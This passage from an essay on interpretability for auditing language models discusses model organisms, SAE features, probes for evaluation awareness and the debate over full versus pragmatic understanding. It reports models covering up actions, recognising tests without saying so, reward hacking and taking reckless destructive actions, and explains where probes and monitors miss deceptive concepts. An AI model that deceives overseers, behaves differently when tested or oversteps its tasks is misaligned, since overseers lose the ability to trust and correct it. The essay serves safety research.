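Success on planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to success on natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined two earlier collections of models with planted behaviours and found that the training had often damaged the models in other ways. In one collection, conversational ability fell to 86% of the original model's. They retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The logit lens, which converts an activation directly into likely words, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Damaged models can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Narrow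 training can also make a tool look better than it is, because it sometimes leaves an obvious trace of its subject in the activations.

AuditBench made some use of shared features. Sheshadri and colleagues applied published SAEs for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B to copies that they had trained further, so they didn't have to train a new SAE for every copy. This relies on similarity between a model and its further-trained copies, which is the easiest kind to obtain. An SAE for the original model may also lack features that the further training created.

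### Internal features in developers' assessments

Developers now use similar tools on their own models before release. Anthropic said it tried SAE features, attribution graphs and other interpretability methods as practical tools in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the company also monitored training. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the model's system card, an automated system periodically sampled transcripts and checked SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. This approach depends on a short list of features chosen in advance, not on a general account of the model.

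In the two cover-ups, the internal evidence mostly supported what people could already read. The model had called its plan "sneaky" and reasoned openly about how wide to make the confidence interval. Internal tools were more useful for detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the model often didn't mention it.

To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in ordinary language. It first removed test transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. In the rest, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, in most cases without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 turns from real use inside the company, seven showed evaluation awareness.

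The model may also have been aware of being tested in some of the other 83% of test turns, even though they showed no sign of it. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness by comparing activations on prompts that mention a test with activations on similar prompts that don't. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one method must be missing cases or flagging some wrongly. When both flagged the same transcript, Anthropic was more confident that the model was aware.

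Anthropic then suppressed three directions related to evaluation awareness in an earlier version of the model. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The increase is evidence that these representations affect behaviour, and Anthropic needed only three directions to find it. The small change in deception is weaker evidence that the model would be equally honest if it believed nobody was testing it, because the model might still have recognised the test in a way the three directions didn't capture.

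Anthropic found it harder to answer broader questions, such as why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common during the later stages of training. It had difficulty tracing the changes to particular representations, and in some cases a simple search of the training data for key phrases was more informative. The effects of individual features also often changed as training went on, so an explanation of what a feature does in one version of a model may not hold for the next.

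Later assessments have continued to use internal evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The models' behaviour in those evaluations had evidently reduced confidence that the risk was very low, and the internal analyses could not provide that confidence by themselves.

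Some outsiders think the cards are still too confident. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* (2026) argues that the model's assessment underestimates evaluation awareness and relies largely on evaluators from the same model family, which may share the model's assumptions. If the evaluators have converged with the model they judge, their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent evaluators.

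### How much understanding to aim for

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends trying to fully understand networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He argues that it can be hard to tell from outside which explanation of a model's behaviour is right, such as whether it is scheming. He compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. He also expects deep knowledge to carry over better to future AI systems, which may be very different from today's. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise wrote that he hopes for something like an MRI scan of AI systems.

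Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. He sees steady progress on weaker measures, including much smaller circuits from models trained to have few connections. He thinks a realistic next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 (2018). He hopes that recurring patterns in small models would then make larger ones easier to study, in which case convergence would at least save researchers work.

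Of these goals, only full understanding would directly support a general claim that something is absent from a model. A commenter on Gao's essay replied that this is why full understanding is unattainable, since answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere invalidates the answer. The commenter suggested that if researchers settle for answers that are only much more reliable, their work is hard to distinguish from pragmatic work. The commenter seems right about certainty, but the distinction may still matter for research priorities, because someone trying to reduce how much of a model is unexplained will choose different projects from someone who needs a working monitor this year.

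Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once shared the more ambitious hope. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues explain why they gave it up to work on tasks where they can measure success. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting and linear probes, and developing new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gives the example of Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simply adding a direction to the activations was more effective than complex methods.

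Neel Nanda said in a July 2025 interview that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want (quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised Nanda's more modest aim as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps.

Taken literally, those two percentages affect a search for deception very differently. Suppose a model uses a deceptive concept on ten occasions. If the tool can detect that concept, and the tool's misses are independent, it will almost certainly catch the model at least once. If the concept is among the 10% that the tool can't detect, the tool will miss it however long anyone watches. Rare concepts are more likely than common ones to be in that 10%. The pragmatic approach therefore works well for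 finding and fixing problems, but evidence that no problem remains has to come from the other techniques.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that nobody is likely to compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph that a person could hold in mind. If that were possible, they say, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. They add that a shorter account would tend to leave out unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. They also point to a decade of disappointing results, including DeepMind's experiment with SAE probes.

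The argument is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation, but few researchers expect one. An explanation that filled a shelf of books would still be far shorter than the weights, and people could consult it without remembering it all. The point about unusual cases is stronger, because an explanation that omits them can't reliably show that a model lacks something. The May 2025 judgement that the returns were roughly nonexistent now looks too harsh. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have since helped an auditing agent find a hidden bias, and other tools for examining model internals have revealed evaluation awareness that didn't appear in a model's output. But the contribution of SAEs has been modest.

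Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns spread across many neurons and use them to monitor and control a model. The success of linear probes supports this approach, since a probe is such a pattern. But the approach has the same limitation as a dictionary. A model could be deceptive without activating the direction that researchers have identified with dishonesty, so they would need other evidence to rule out deception.
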